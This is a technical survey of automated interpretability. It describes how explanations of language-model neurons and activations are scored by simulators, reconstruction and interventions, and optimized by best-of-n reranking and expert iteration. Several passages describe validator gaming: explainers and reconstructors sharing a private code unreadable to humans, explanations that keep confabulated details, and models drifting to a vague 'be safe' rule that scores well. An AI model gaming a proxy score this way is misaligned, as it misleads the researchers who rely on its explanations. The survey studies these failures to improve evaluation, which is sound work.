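# Optimizing explainers against a validator: best-of-n reranking, expert iteration and policy-gradient training

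## How explanations are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside other models and how those models behave. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at every token it computes many thousands of numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Researchers want to know what a neuron responds to, what a list of activations (an activation vector) encodes, or what rule a model follows when it refuses a request. Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have a second language model, the explainer, write the explanations. They then use a validator, a procedure or model that gives each explanation a numerical score for how well one can predict or reconstruct something from it.

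In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used an explainer and a validator to write and score descriptions of 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. For one neuron, the explainer wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few sample words, and the validator gave this description a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A human-written description of the same neuron scored 0.74.

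A program that can rank explanations can also pick the best of many, or provide the signal for training the explainer to write better ones. But the score is only a proxy for the accuracy and usefulness that readers want, so optimization can raise the score without improving the explanations.

### Notation

Let the input x be the thing to explain, together with any evidence the explainer gets about it. x can be a neuron and the passages that activate it most, a single activation vector, a pair of chatbot responses, or a category of user requests. The explanation z is a piece of text. A language model usually writes different explanations when asked about the same x twice, so we treat the explainer as a distribution π(z|x), the probability of writing z given x. The validator's score is r(x,z).

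Quality, q(x,z), is how accurate and useful the explanation really is. Researchers cannot compute q directly, so they estimate it from human ratings, artificial cases with known answers, or tests that the validator does not run. If r and q always rose and fell together, the choice among optimization methods would depend only on the resources each one needs.

### The explain, simulate, score loop

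Most of this work follows a pattern set by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls their method the dominant framework in the field. They set out to explain all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4, a far larger model, both to write the explanations and to check them.

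As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token, and selected the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts, with an activation value beside every token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 then received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the activation on every token as a number from 0 to 10. A validator that works this way is called a simulator. To get each prediction, the method multiplies each value from 0 to 10 by the probability the model gives it and sums the results, so the prediction need not be a whole number.

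The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations over all tokens of the test excerpts:

r(x,z) = cov(a, â) / (σ(a) · σ(â))

Here a is the list of real activations, â is the list of predictions made from z, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation. This correlation is the simulation score. It equals 1 when the predictions are an increasing linear function of the real activations and is near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts exactly half the true activation everywhere still gets 1.

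In its post of the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or higher, but that the vast majority of explanations score poorly. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. The OpenAI team raised average scores by using a more capable explainer and by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. To revise an explanation, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron actually responded to them, and rewrote the text.

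The format of the evidence shown to the explainer also affects the quality of its explanations. The original prompt listed each token and its activation on a separate line, which used about four times as many tokens as the text alone and was hard for a human to follow. Lee and colleagues replaced it with the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212. The mean rating from five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant, so the new format probably helped partly because GPT-3.5 had trouble reading the original one.

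Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, insert the vector they want explained directly into the explainer's input, where the numerical representation of a word would normally go, and include no example passages. The explainer has to learn how to read such a vector from training, so it depends on training much more than an explainer that summarizes excerpts does.

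### Which text to test on

A simulation score depends on the excerpts used to compute it. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random passages may contain nothing that activates a given neuron, leaving little to correlate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the OpenAI loop to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active components. Its test set for each feature mixes five highly activating fragments with five random ones, because a random sample of only 640 tokens would probably miss strong activations for all but the most common features. Bills and colleagues reported scores both on random text alone and on such a mixture, which they called top-and-random.

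Choi and colleagues use the twenty excerpts with the highest activations, taken from text the explainer has not seen, and five random excerpts. The random excerpts penalize over-broad descriptions. For example, if the explainer described the neuron that responds to reinforcement-learning terms as "technical language", a simulator working from that description would predict high activation in many of the right places on the top excerpts, and the score would suffer little. But it would also predict high activation on a random passage about car engines, where the neuron is inactive, and the correlation would fall. With a precise description, the simulator would predict high activation on the top excerpts and low activation on the random ones, which raises the correlation.

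Five random excerpts, though, can expose an explanation that is far too broad but will usually miss one that is only slightly too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the score suffers only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of catching the error with five of them is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. When one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the error is missed more than 99% of the time. The same calculation applies to the set that Choi and colleagues use, which also has five random excerpts.

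Huang and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They drew 300 explanations from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI release. For each, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that the explanation covers and put them into sentences, and they checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the explanation covered it. The neurons fired on 64% of what their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of what the neurons fired on. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

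Within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with better results (the correlation was −0.1). This correlation should be interpreted cautiously, because all 300 explanations scored near the top and their scores varied little. The precision and recall figures are more informative because they describe the explanations that the validator rated best, which are the ones selection would keep.

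One remedy is to run the test in reverse. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes Summarize and Score, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues. A language model writes new text to fit the explanation, and the score is how far that text raises the unit's activation above its level on unrelated text, in standard deviations. An explanation that is too broad will produce text that doesn't activate the neuron, so this test catches errors that random excerpts miss. It doesn't catch explanations that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all years and the explanation mentions only 2000, the new text will be about 2000 and the neuron will still respond to it.

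Simulation itself has other gaps. Most of the test text comes from the very top of the activation range, so the score reflects little of what a neuron does at moderate levels. Choi and colleagues found that behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on that lower range. A high score also describes a correlation between text and activation, which OpenAI warns may break down on unfamiliar text. The score doesn't measure how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences, and the explanation "activates on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

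### A small simulator trained in two stages

Checking one explanation with GPT-4 is slow, and optimization needs many explanations checked. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the largest open models could have hundreds of millions or even billions of autoencoder features to explain. A simulator that works from instructions alone has to be a large model, and its prompt is long because it includes a separator and a placeholder for every token of test text. Scoring also requires the simulator's token probabilities, which most proprietary models do not expose.

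Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator, training it further on examples of the task. It reads a description and an excerpt and directly outputs an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token. One training example pairs the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", and the correct answer is the neuron's true activation level on each of the sentence's eight tokens. The input needs no instructions, sample problems or placeholders, so each check takes much less compute.

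The simulator should learn from accurate descriptions, because those are the ones it will have to simulate faithfully. But accurate descriptions are expensive to write by hand, and selecting them automatically already requires a simulator. The team worked around this in two stages. First, they took 2,109 neurons, treated strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate cases, and paired every test excerpt with a description drawn at random from the explainer's candidates. Training on the resulting 105,000 or so examples produced a rough but usable simulator. They then used it to rank the explainer's candidates for 2,000 new neurons, and fine-tuned a second simulator on only the top-ranked description for each neuron, paired with five of the 25 test excerpts. They used the second simulator for all later scoring.

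The fine-tuned simulator gives higher scores than a prompted model. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the team's automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 under the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 under Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the OpenAI-style prompt. Choi and colleagues expected a gap, since fine-tuning makes a model better at its task, especially on inputs like those in its training data. They also note that a fine-tuned simulator could learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would see, and then give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to interpret. Such links could carry over through the second round of training, which uses descriptions that an earlier simulator preferred. Descriptions from a human expert scored lower than the automatic ones under both simulators, which is some evidence that the fine-tuned simulator does not rank descriptions by such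 links alone.

A simulation score means little without at least the simulator's name and a description of how the test text was built. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which runs the same 0-to-10 test with Gemini Flash, states in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores. Simulators can be much smaller than Gemini Flash. One scorer in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a paper on structural shortcuts in the data behind these evaluations, is a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, trained on snippets from 360 features to predict whether each token makes the feature fire.

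### Rebuilding an activation vector

Simulation follows one neuron across many passages, whereas a reconstruction test uses the whole activation vector at one point in one passage. The explainer receives this vector, h, and writes an explanation, z. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of h. The explanation's score is r(x,z) = −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative squared distance between the two vectors, so a closer estimate scores higher.

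Squared distances are hard to compare between models, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations and the explanations sampled for them, and h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always guesses the mean. That reconstructor has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that reconstructing from the explanations gives 70% less error than always guessing the mean. A reconstructor that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative FVE.

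This score is useful because nobody has to supply correct explanations or pick test passages. The rebuilt vector is compared with the original. But the formula doesn't require z to be readable, or even to have a meaning related to h. If the explainer and reconstructor shared a private code, in which a certain odd phrase stood for a certain direction in the vector, FVE would be high and a human reader would learn nothing. Explanations can also contain false statements, because a false detail lowers the score only if it makes the rebuilt vector worse. The explanations in this work usually get the general theme right, but they contain confabulations, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text.

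Squared error also gives the most weight to whatever moves the vector most. If a property that a researcher cares about, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, shifts the vector only a little, an explanation that omits it scores almost as well as one that includes it.

### Changing something and watching the model

Simulation and reconstruction both ask what an activation goes along with. To find out what it does, one has to intervene, and Bills and colleagues had such a test from the start. In ablation scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht lay it out, the researcher runs the model on a text but overwrites the neuron's real activations with the ones the simulator predicted from the explanation, and then compares the model's output probabilities with the originals:

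ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(simulated, original)] / E[JSD(mean, original)]

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the denominator, the neuron's average activation replaces its real activations. The score has the same form as FVE but uses error in the model's output instead of error in the vector. Bills and colleagues regarded this as the gold standard but found it compute-intensive, so they mostly used correlation after checking that it was a reasonable proxy.

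Huang and colleagues ran a stricter causal test. If a neuron represents the concept "years", then replacing its value on "The year after 2023 is" with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried this with groups of neurons chosen by their explanation scores. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, and far less than neurons picked by how well their activations tracked the relevant words. They found no single neuron whose replacement changed the model's answer. These results partly reflect the limits of explaining neurons one at a time, since a concept may be spread over hundreds of them, in which case no explanation of one neuron could pass the test. But they do show that a high simulation score is poor evidence about what a neuron does.

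An intervention can also change a model's input text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains reward models, which score chatbot responses for developers to use in training. Each explanation names a behaviour that supposedly raises the score. A language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

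Such a test gives better evidence of causation than a correlation can, but it is less reliable when the edit changes more than the behaviour being tested. The rewriting model has to keep unrelated content the same as far as possible, but adding a worked example, for instance, also makes the response longer. The pass mark depends only on the direction of the change in reward, so a behaviour that barely affects the reward can pass alongside the one that mainly explains it. A pass on one pair of responses also does not establish that the model rewards the behaviour elsewhere.

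### Comparing a stated rule with behaviour

A model can write explanations of its own behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and in a separate conversation give it an actual request of that kind. The model therefore cannot see its stated rule when it responds, or its response when it states the rule. A judge then scores whether the two agree. If the explanation is a number, such as the probability that a simulated coin lands heads, the judge can be a formula that computes the likelihood of the model's own coin flips under the bias it reported. If the explanation is a rule in English, the judge has to be another language model or a panel of them.

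This scoring handles vague rules poorly. Pres and colleagues found that models drifted towards reporting the principle "be safe" in every situation. No response clearly contradicts that rule, but readers can't use it to predict when the model will refuse. One countermeasure is their panel of judges, each instructed to follow a different ethical theory. Judges who start from different premises should disagree about a vague rule but agree about a precise one.

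The choice of test requests can hide the same problem, because a validator can penalize only the errors that its test set exposes. The "2001" example in the neuron case showed a similar difficulty. If the model complies with every request in the set, a rule that states exactly when it refuses scores no higher than one that never mentions refusal. Pres and colleagues ran into this with Qwen3-8B, which is permissive, so the refusal half of its rules had nothing to apply to.

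### Turning scores into better explanations

One way to train an explainer on these scores is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on pairs of an input and a target text. It adjusts the model's weights to make the model more likely to write the target. In the notation above, with z* for the target explanation, training lowers the average of −log π(z*|x). Li and colleagues define the target for each feature of a model as the explanation with the highest simulation score, so the explainer learns by imitation to write explanations that the validator scores highly.

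Reinforcement learning trains the explainer without a target text. The explainer writes an explanation, which receives a numerical reward, and an update makes that output more or less likely. The reward is usually the score r(x,z), sometimes with an extra term to discourage a known way of exploiting the score. Unlike imitation, which limits the explainer to existing texts, reinforcement learning can lead it to kinds of text that nobody has written or checked.

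Researchers therefore keep track of how far training has carried the explainer from its starting point, and the usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write π₀ for the explainer before training. Take explanations from the trained explainer, compute log π(z|x) − log π₀(z|x) for each, and average. The result is 0 if training has changed nothing. If the trained explainer gives each of its explanations ten times the probability that the original would have given it, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Many training setups subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

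average of r(x,z) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

A larger β keeps the explainer closer to its original way of writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit a penalty of this kind, along with a suitable starting point, for keeping their explanations readable even though their objective doesn't reward readability. The penalty can preserve only what the starting model π₀ already does, and if π₀ makes false claims, staying close to it preserves those too.

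Three methods use the scores to improve explanations. Best-of-n sampling draws n explanations of the same x, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest r, without changing the explainer's weights. Expert iteration selects explanations this way for many inputs, fine-tunes the explainer on them, and repeats the cycle with the updated explainer. Policy-gradient training, a reinforcement-learning method, updates the explainer directly from the rewards, raising or lowering the probability of each sampled explanation in proportion to its reward.

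## Sampling many explanations and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n explanations, is the simplest way to use a validator's scores. The scoring and selection are also called reranking. The method works even with a proprietary model that researchers can only send prompts to. The n candidates, z₁ to zₙ, are independent samples from the explainer, so researchers can generate and score them in parallel. In the revision loop that OpenAI tried in 2023, by contrast, each new version had to wait for test results on the previous one. However, best-of-n never improves the explainer, and each new x needs another n samples.

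### Five descriptions of one neuron

Choi and colleagues used best-of-n in 2024 to build their database of neuron descriptions. One of their examples is neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or L31/N8883 for short. The explainer saw excerpts that strongly activate this neuron, among them a capitalized notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about data sets and an Italian one about black holes. It produced these five candidates, some of them shortened here:

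| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Delimited terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |

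The excerpts share the letters "ab", or their Cyrillic equivalent, rather than a topic: the notice contains "ABLE", the Italian sentence "stabilito", and the Russian one "наборов" ("naborov"). Three of the candidates propose a shared topic and score 0.08 or less. Best-of-5 returns the candidate that lists word fragments, which scores 0.86, compared with an average of 0.25 for a candidate picked at random.

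The validator scored the candidates on excerpts that the explainer had not seen, so a description that fitted only the explainer's own excerpts would have scored badly. But best-of-n selects whole explanations and has no step for checking or removing individual items, such as "aty" and "EB" in the winning explanation, which don't fit the "ab" pattern.

### Why each extra sample adds less

If the explainer had written only a random subset of these five candidates, the best score would average 0.25 with one candidate, 0.45 with two, 0.61 with three and 0.74 with four, compared with 0.86 with all five. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

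A new sample only helps if it scores higher than every earlier one. When the samples are independent and ties are rare, each of the first n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the newest one is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). The second sample therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of improving the result, and the 26th has a 1 in 26 chance.

How much the score rises depends on how the candidates' scores spread out. If the scores for one x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected score of the winner is

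E[best of n] = μ + σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for n = 1, about 1.16 for n = 5, 1.97 for n = 25 and 2.25 for n = 50. The first four extra samples therefore gain 1.16 standard deviations, the next twenty gain another 0.80, and the 25 after that gain only 0.28. For large n, m(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n), which is very slow. Real simulation scores cannot exceed 1, and one good candidate can stand far above the others, as with L31/N8883, so the normal model is only a rough guide.

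Choi and colleagues measured how the gains shrink in practice. With GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, before any fine-tuning, they averaged the best-of-n score over 2,000 random neurons for n up to 50. They then fitted a power law with a ceiling, a curve of the form

s(n) = s∞ − c · n^(−α)

where s∞ is the ceiling and c and α are positive constants. They fitted it only to the results up to n = 25, and it correctly predicted the averages between 26 and 50. A team can use a curve like this to estimate what another 25 samples would gain before paying for them. The ceiling is less certain, because it describes values of n far beyond any that they sampled.

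### Variety among the candidates

In the formula above, the gain from sampling is proportional to σ, so an explainer with a lower average score can still produce the best explanation if its candidates' scores vary more. Suppose one explainer's scores for a neuron average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another's average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With one sample each, the first explainer is better. With 25 samples each, the best explanation should score about 0.50 for the first explainer and about 0.59 for the second.

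Best-of-n sampling needs candidates that differ in what they claim, because rewording an explanation changes its score little. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this for features of sparse autoencoders by scoring paraphrases of the same explanation on the same test text. For simulation scores, the intraclass correlation (the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features) was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other, so rewording accounted for little of the variance.

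Choi and colleagues varied the prompt between samples to get more diverse candidates. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 activating excerpts and one worked example drawn at random from 19 neuron puzzles with known answers. They didn't compare this with a fixed prompt, so the effect of varying it is unknown.

They did measure other changes to the prompt. Including more worked examples lowered the average best-of-n score at every n, on 1,000 neurons. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, also lowered the score, on 2,000 neurons. Choi and colleagues suggest that both changes made the descriptions more alike. They acknowledge that this can't fully explain the effect of the worked examples, because the scores were lower even at n = 1, where variety cannot matter. The chain-of-thought result is also hard to interpret, because the team wrote only two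 worked examples for that prompt, so the explainer had fewer examples as well as a new instruction. A direct test of their suggestion would compare how widely the scores for a single neuron spread under each prompt.

Marking the most active tokens in the excerpts with brackets also gave higher scores than writing an activation value beside every token. The first comparison was unfair because the fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions written with the bracketed format. The team therefore repeated it on 100 neurons with a prompted simulator, and the bracketed format still scored higher.

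### Twenty-five samples against a human expert

Choi and colleagues also compared their automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same excerpts as the explainer and could check each attempt against the fine-tuned simulator before revising it. For each neuron, the team used one set of excerpts to pick the best automatic description and the best human description, then scored both on another set.

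The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automatic one scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. But the fine-tuned simulator had been trained on a similar explainer's descriptions, so it might have been biased towards their style. The team ran a second comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted to simulate the neurons without fine-tuning. The automatic descriptions then averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34, and the automatic one scored higher for 65 neurons. Both differences were statistically significant, though the evidence for the second was weaker (p = 0.02).

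Two features of the set-up favoured the automatic explainer. It was a version of GPT-4o-mini that the team had already fine-tuned on earlier winners, so the result doesn't measure best-of-n alone. It also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. Under the normal model, the best of three independent draws lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 lies 1.97 above it. The expert's attempts were not independent, since each could build on the last, but the explainer's extra attempts could still account for much of its lead.

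The human baseline was strong in other respects. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the team chose the one who consistently scored higher, who was also an author of the paper. This expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The comparison is therefore good evidence that using a validator to pick the best of 25 automatic descriptions can match a few minutes of skilled human work, by the validator's own measure, but not that a single automatic description beats a single human one.

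### Why the winner's score is too high

The winning explanation's score usually overstates how well it will do on new text because of selection bias. Each candidate's score comes from a limited set of excerpts, which happen to suit some candidates better than others, so best-of-n selection favours lucky explanations as well as good ones.

To see how large the effect can be, split each measured score into two parts:

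vᵢ = sᵢ + eᵢ

Here sᵢ is the average score that candidate i would get over many sets of excerpts, and eᵢ is its luck on this particular set. Luck that all the candidates share, such as an unusually easy set, doesn't affect which one wins, so eᵢ includes only the part that differs between them. If both parts are normal and independent, with standard deviations σₛ and σₑ, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

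m(n) · √(σₛ² + σₑ²)

and only a fraction σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²) of that lead remains on fresh excerpts.

Suppose σₛ is 0.15, σₑ is 0.05 and n is 25. The winner appears to lead the average candidate by 0.31, of which 0.28 is real and 0.03 is luck. If all 25 candidates were equally good, so that σₛ was 0, the winner would still appear to lead by 0.10, but none of that lead would survive on new text. Selection bias is therefore worst when the candidates hardly differ in quality, and it grows with n.

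Choi and colleagues guarded against this bias by dividing their text into three equal parts. The explainer received excerpts from the first part, the validator's scores on the second (the validation set) determined the winner, and the third (the test set) stayed unused until the end. For 100 random neurons, the best-of-25 winners scored an average of 0.04 lower on the test set than on the validation set. The two sets of scores were highly correlated across neurons, and the team concluded that the bias was not a major problem at n = 25.

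This correction applies to only some of their results. The comparison with the human expert used test scores, so selection bias doesn't inflate the 0.61. The scaling curve and the prompt comparisons used validation scores, because also scoring on the test set would have taken more compute. Part of the curve's rise is therefore luck, and a curve based on test scores would probably rise a little less.

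Fresh test data corrects the winner's reported score but doesn't change which candidate was chosen. Choosing better requires reducing σₑ by scoring each candidate on more excerpts, which means sampling fewer candidates if the budget for running the validator is fixed. Extra excerpts help more when the leading candidates have nearly equal scores, while wide variation in quality makes it more useful to sample extra candidates.

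*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests that this noise can be severe. When the researchers redrew the activating examples for about 250 features in each of two models, the intraclass correlation of the simulation scores was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other, so a feature's score on one draw was essentially useless for predicting its score on the next. But each redraw also produced a new explanation, so the result mixes changes in the explanation with changes in the test text. The correlation also compares different features, whereas best-of-n compares explanations of the same feature. Choi and colleagues kept each explanation fixed between the validation and test sets and found highly correlated scores, so new explanations may account for a good part of the instability.

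Fresh excerpts cannot correct an error in the validator. If the simulator overrates a certain style of description, it will do so on the test set too, so similar validation and test scores don't rule out this error. Scoring the winners with a different simulator, as in the human comparison, is a better check if the two simulators don't share the error.

### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n always takes the top score, even when the runner-up is behind by less than the noise. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a gentler version. It draws and scores n candidates as before, then chooses one at random, with probability

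P(choose zᵢ) = exp(r(x,zᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x,zⱼ)/λ)

The sum runs over all n candidates, and the temperature λ controls how strongly the score affects the choice. As λ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows very large, every candidate becomes equally likely, which is the same as taking a single sample from the explainer.

For the five descriptions of L31/N8883, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 selects the highest-scoring one about 90% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 53% of the time, the description that scored 0.28 gets 16%, and the other three get about 10% each. The average score at 0.5 is 0.51, compared with 0.86 for always choosing the best. The drop is large because one candidate is clearly best. If the top two scores had been 0.86 and 0.85, choosing between them almost at random would have barely lowered the average.

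Soft best-of-n also has a close link to reinforcement learning. As n grows with λ fixed, the distribution of its outputs approaches

π*(z|x) ∝ π₀(z|x) · exp(r(x,z)/λ)

which gives each explanation its original probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution, with β in the place of λ, but gets there by changing the explainer's weights.

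The paper proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between this target and the outputs of soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At λ = 0.5 and n = 25, this bound is about 0.06, so the outputs are very close to the target. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 100,000 samples. The bound is therefore useful for mild selection but gives little information about strong selection. The paper doesn't test the method on explanations of neurons or activations.

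Ordinary best-of-n is the natural choice for a database that publishes one description per neuron, since a reader gains nothing from a deliberately weaker description. Soft best-of-n makes more sense for someone who needs a varied set of good explanations or doesn't trust small differences in the score.

### Newer evidence on reranking

The measurements by Choi and colleagues date from October 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini, which current models far surpass, so the absolute scores are outdated. But the shrinking gains and the selection bias also apply to newer explainers, because both follow from taking a maximum.

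In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) measured best-of-n on the related task of describing a hidden trait in a set of training data. In their main example, a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can also come to prefer cats, although the numbers contain no reference to them. Hu and colleagues try to recover the instruction from the numbers alone.

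They first use gradient descent to find a block of vectors that, in place of a written instruction, makes the model likely to produce the data. They then ask the model to put this block into words, which gives a candidate description. They score each candidate by giving it to the model as its instruction and computing the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the data, so lower is better.

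Their own method replaces best-of-n with beam search, which builds a description one sentence at a time, usually over 12 rounds. In each round, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial descriptions, scores all 64 results and keeps the best four. Best-of-n scored the same number of candidates, but each was a complete description.

| Task | Best-of-n | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
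| Name the animal, when an instruction created the trait | 18 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| Name the animal, when an edit to the activations created the trait | 9 of 108 runs | 22 of 108 runs |
| Identify flattery of users in preference data | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Identify harmful intent in preference data | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The last two rows show how often a language model could guess the trait after reading the recovered description. The methods tied on the easy task, but best-of-n did clearly worse on the harder ones, even though it averaged more than 600 candidates per run in the second row. Best-of-n completes every description, including those with bad openings, while beam search drops a bad opening after one sentence and uses the rest of its budget on better ones. This works because, as Hu and colleagues found, the score of the first few sentences generally predicts the score of the whole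 description.

In roughly a third of the runs in the second row, beam search found a description that named the right animal but chose a more generic one because it fitted the data better. More samples would not have helped in those runs, since the validator scored the wrong description higher.

The preference data shows the same mismatch between score and quality. Hu and colleagues tested two traits on five models, and in three of the ten cases best-of-n reached a lower loss than beam search on held-out data. In all three, its descriptions were less useful for guessing the trait, two by a wide margin (0.30 against 0.87, and 0.37 against 0.87). Each figure averages only three runs, so the individual cases are noisy, but they still show why comparisons of reranking methods should include a measure of quality that wasn't used for selection.

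Sampling several explanations can also help estimate how good a single one will be. *VERS* (2026), which edits explanations to steer a small reasoning model, samples three per activation and averages their FVE, getting 0.63 on new text. Reporting the best of the three would give a higher number for the same explainer, so FVE figures are comparable only if multiple samples are treated the same way.

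Reranking by reconstruction would also do little to remove false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones on average, but the difference was noisy within any one text. A candidate with an invented name could therefore easily outscore one without it. They also generated explanations at each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

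## Training the explainer on its best explanations

Best-of-n sampling has to be repeated for every neuron, and *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that it can take a lot of compute. But the best explanations may share traits that a model could learn, such as describing spelling patterns as well as topics. Fine-tuning the explainer on its own highest-scoring explanations is a way to teach it those traits, so that even a single sample scores higher. Doing this once is distillation. Expert iteration repeats it, sampling from the improved explainer each time.

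### The loop

Round t starts with an explainer πₜ and a set of training inputs, such as a few thousand neurons. Each round has four steps:

1. For each input x, sample n explanations from πₜ.
2. Score them with the validator.
3. Keep the explanation with the highest score, z*(x).
4. Fine-tune the explainer on the pairs of x and z*(x), which gives πₜ₊₁.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the winners as targets, so it minimizes

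L(π) = −average over x of log π(z*(x)|x)

For neuron L31/N8883, the target would be the description that lists word fragments. The four losing descriptions don't enter the loss at all.

Best-of-n always returns a winner, even when every candidate is bad. A neuron whose best description scores 0.05 therefore counts as much in this loss as one whose best description scores 0.9. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe a loss that avoids this by keeping all the samples and weighting each by its reward:

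L(π) = −average of r(x,z) · log π(z|x)

Of the five descriptions of L31/N8883, the highest-scoring one would carry 68% of the weight. A neuron with only bad candidates would have little influence. The rewards must not be negative, so a correlation score would need to be shifted or clipped first.

### From board games to language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration to train a program to play the board game Hex. Their expert is a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations before it moves. Their apprentice is a neural network that picks a move immediately. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches for a strong move in each position, and the apprentice trains to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes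 the expert stronger. In one test, search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. When the method is applied to explanations, the apprentice is the explainer, and the expert is the same explainer with a validator that chooses the best of its n samples.

According to Anthony and colleagues, the progress of each round depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice, which caps the possible gain, and on how close the new apprentice comes to the expert it imitates.

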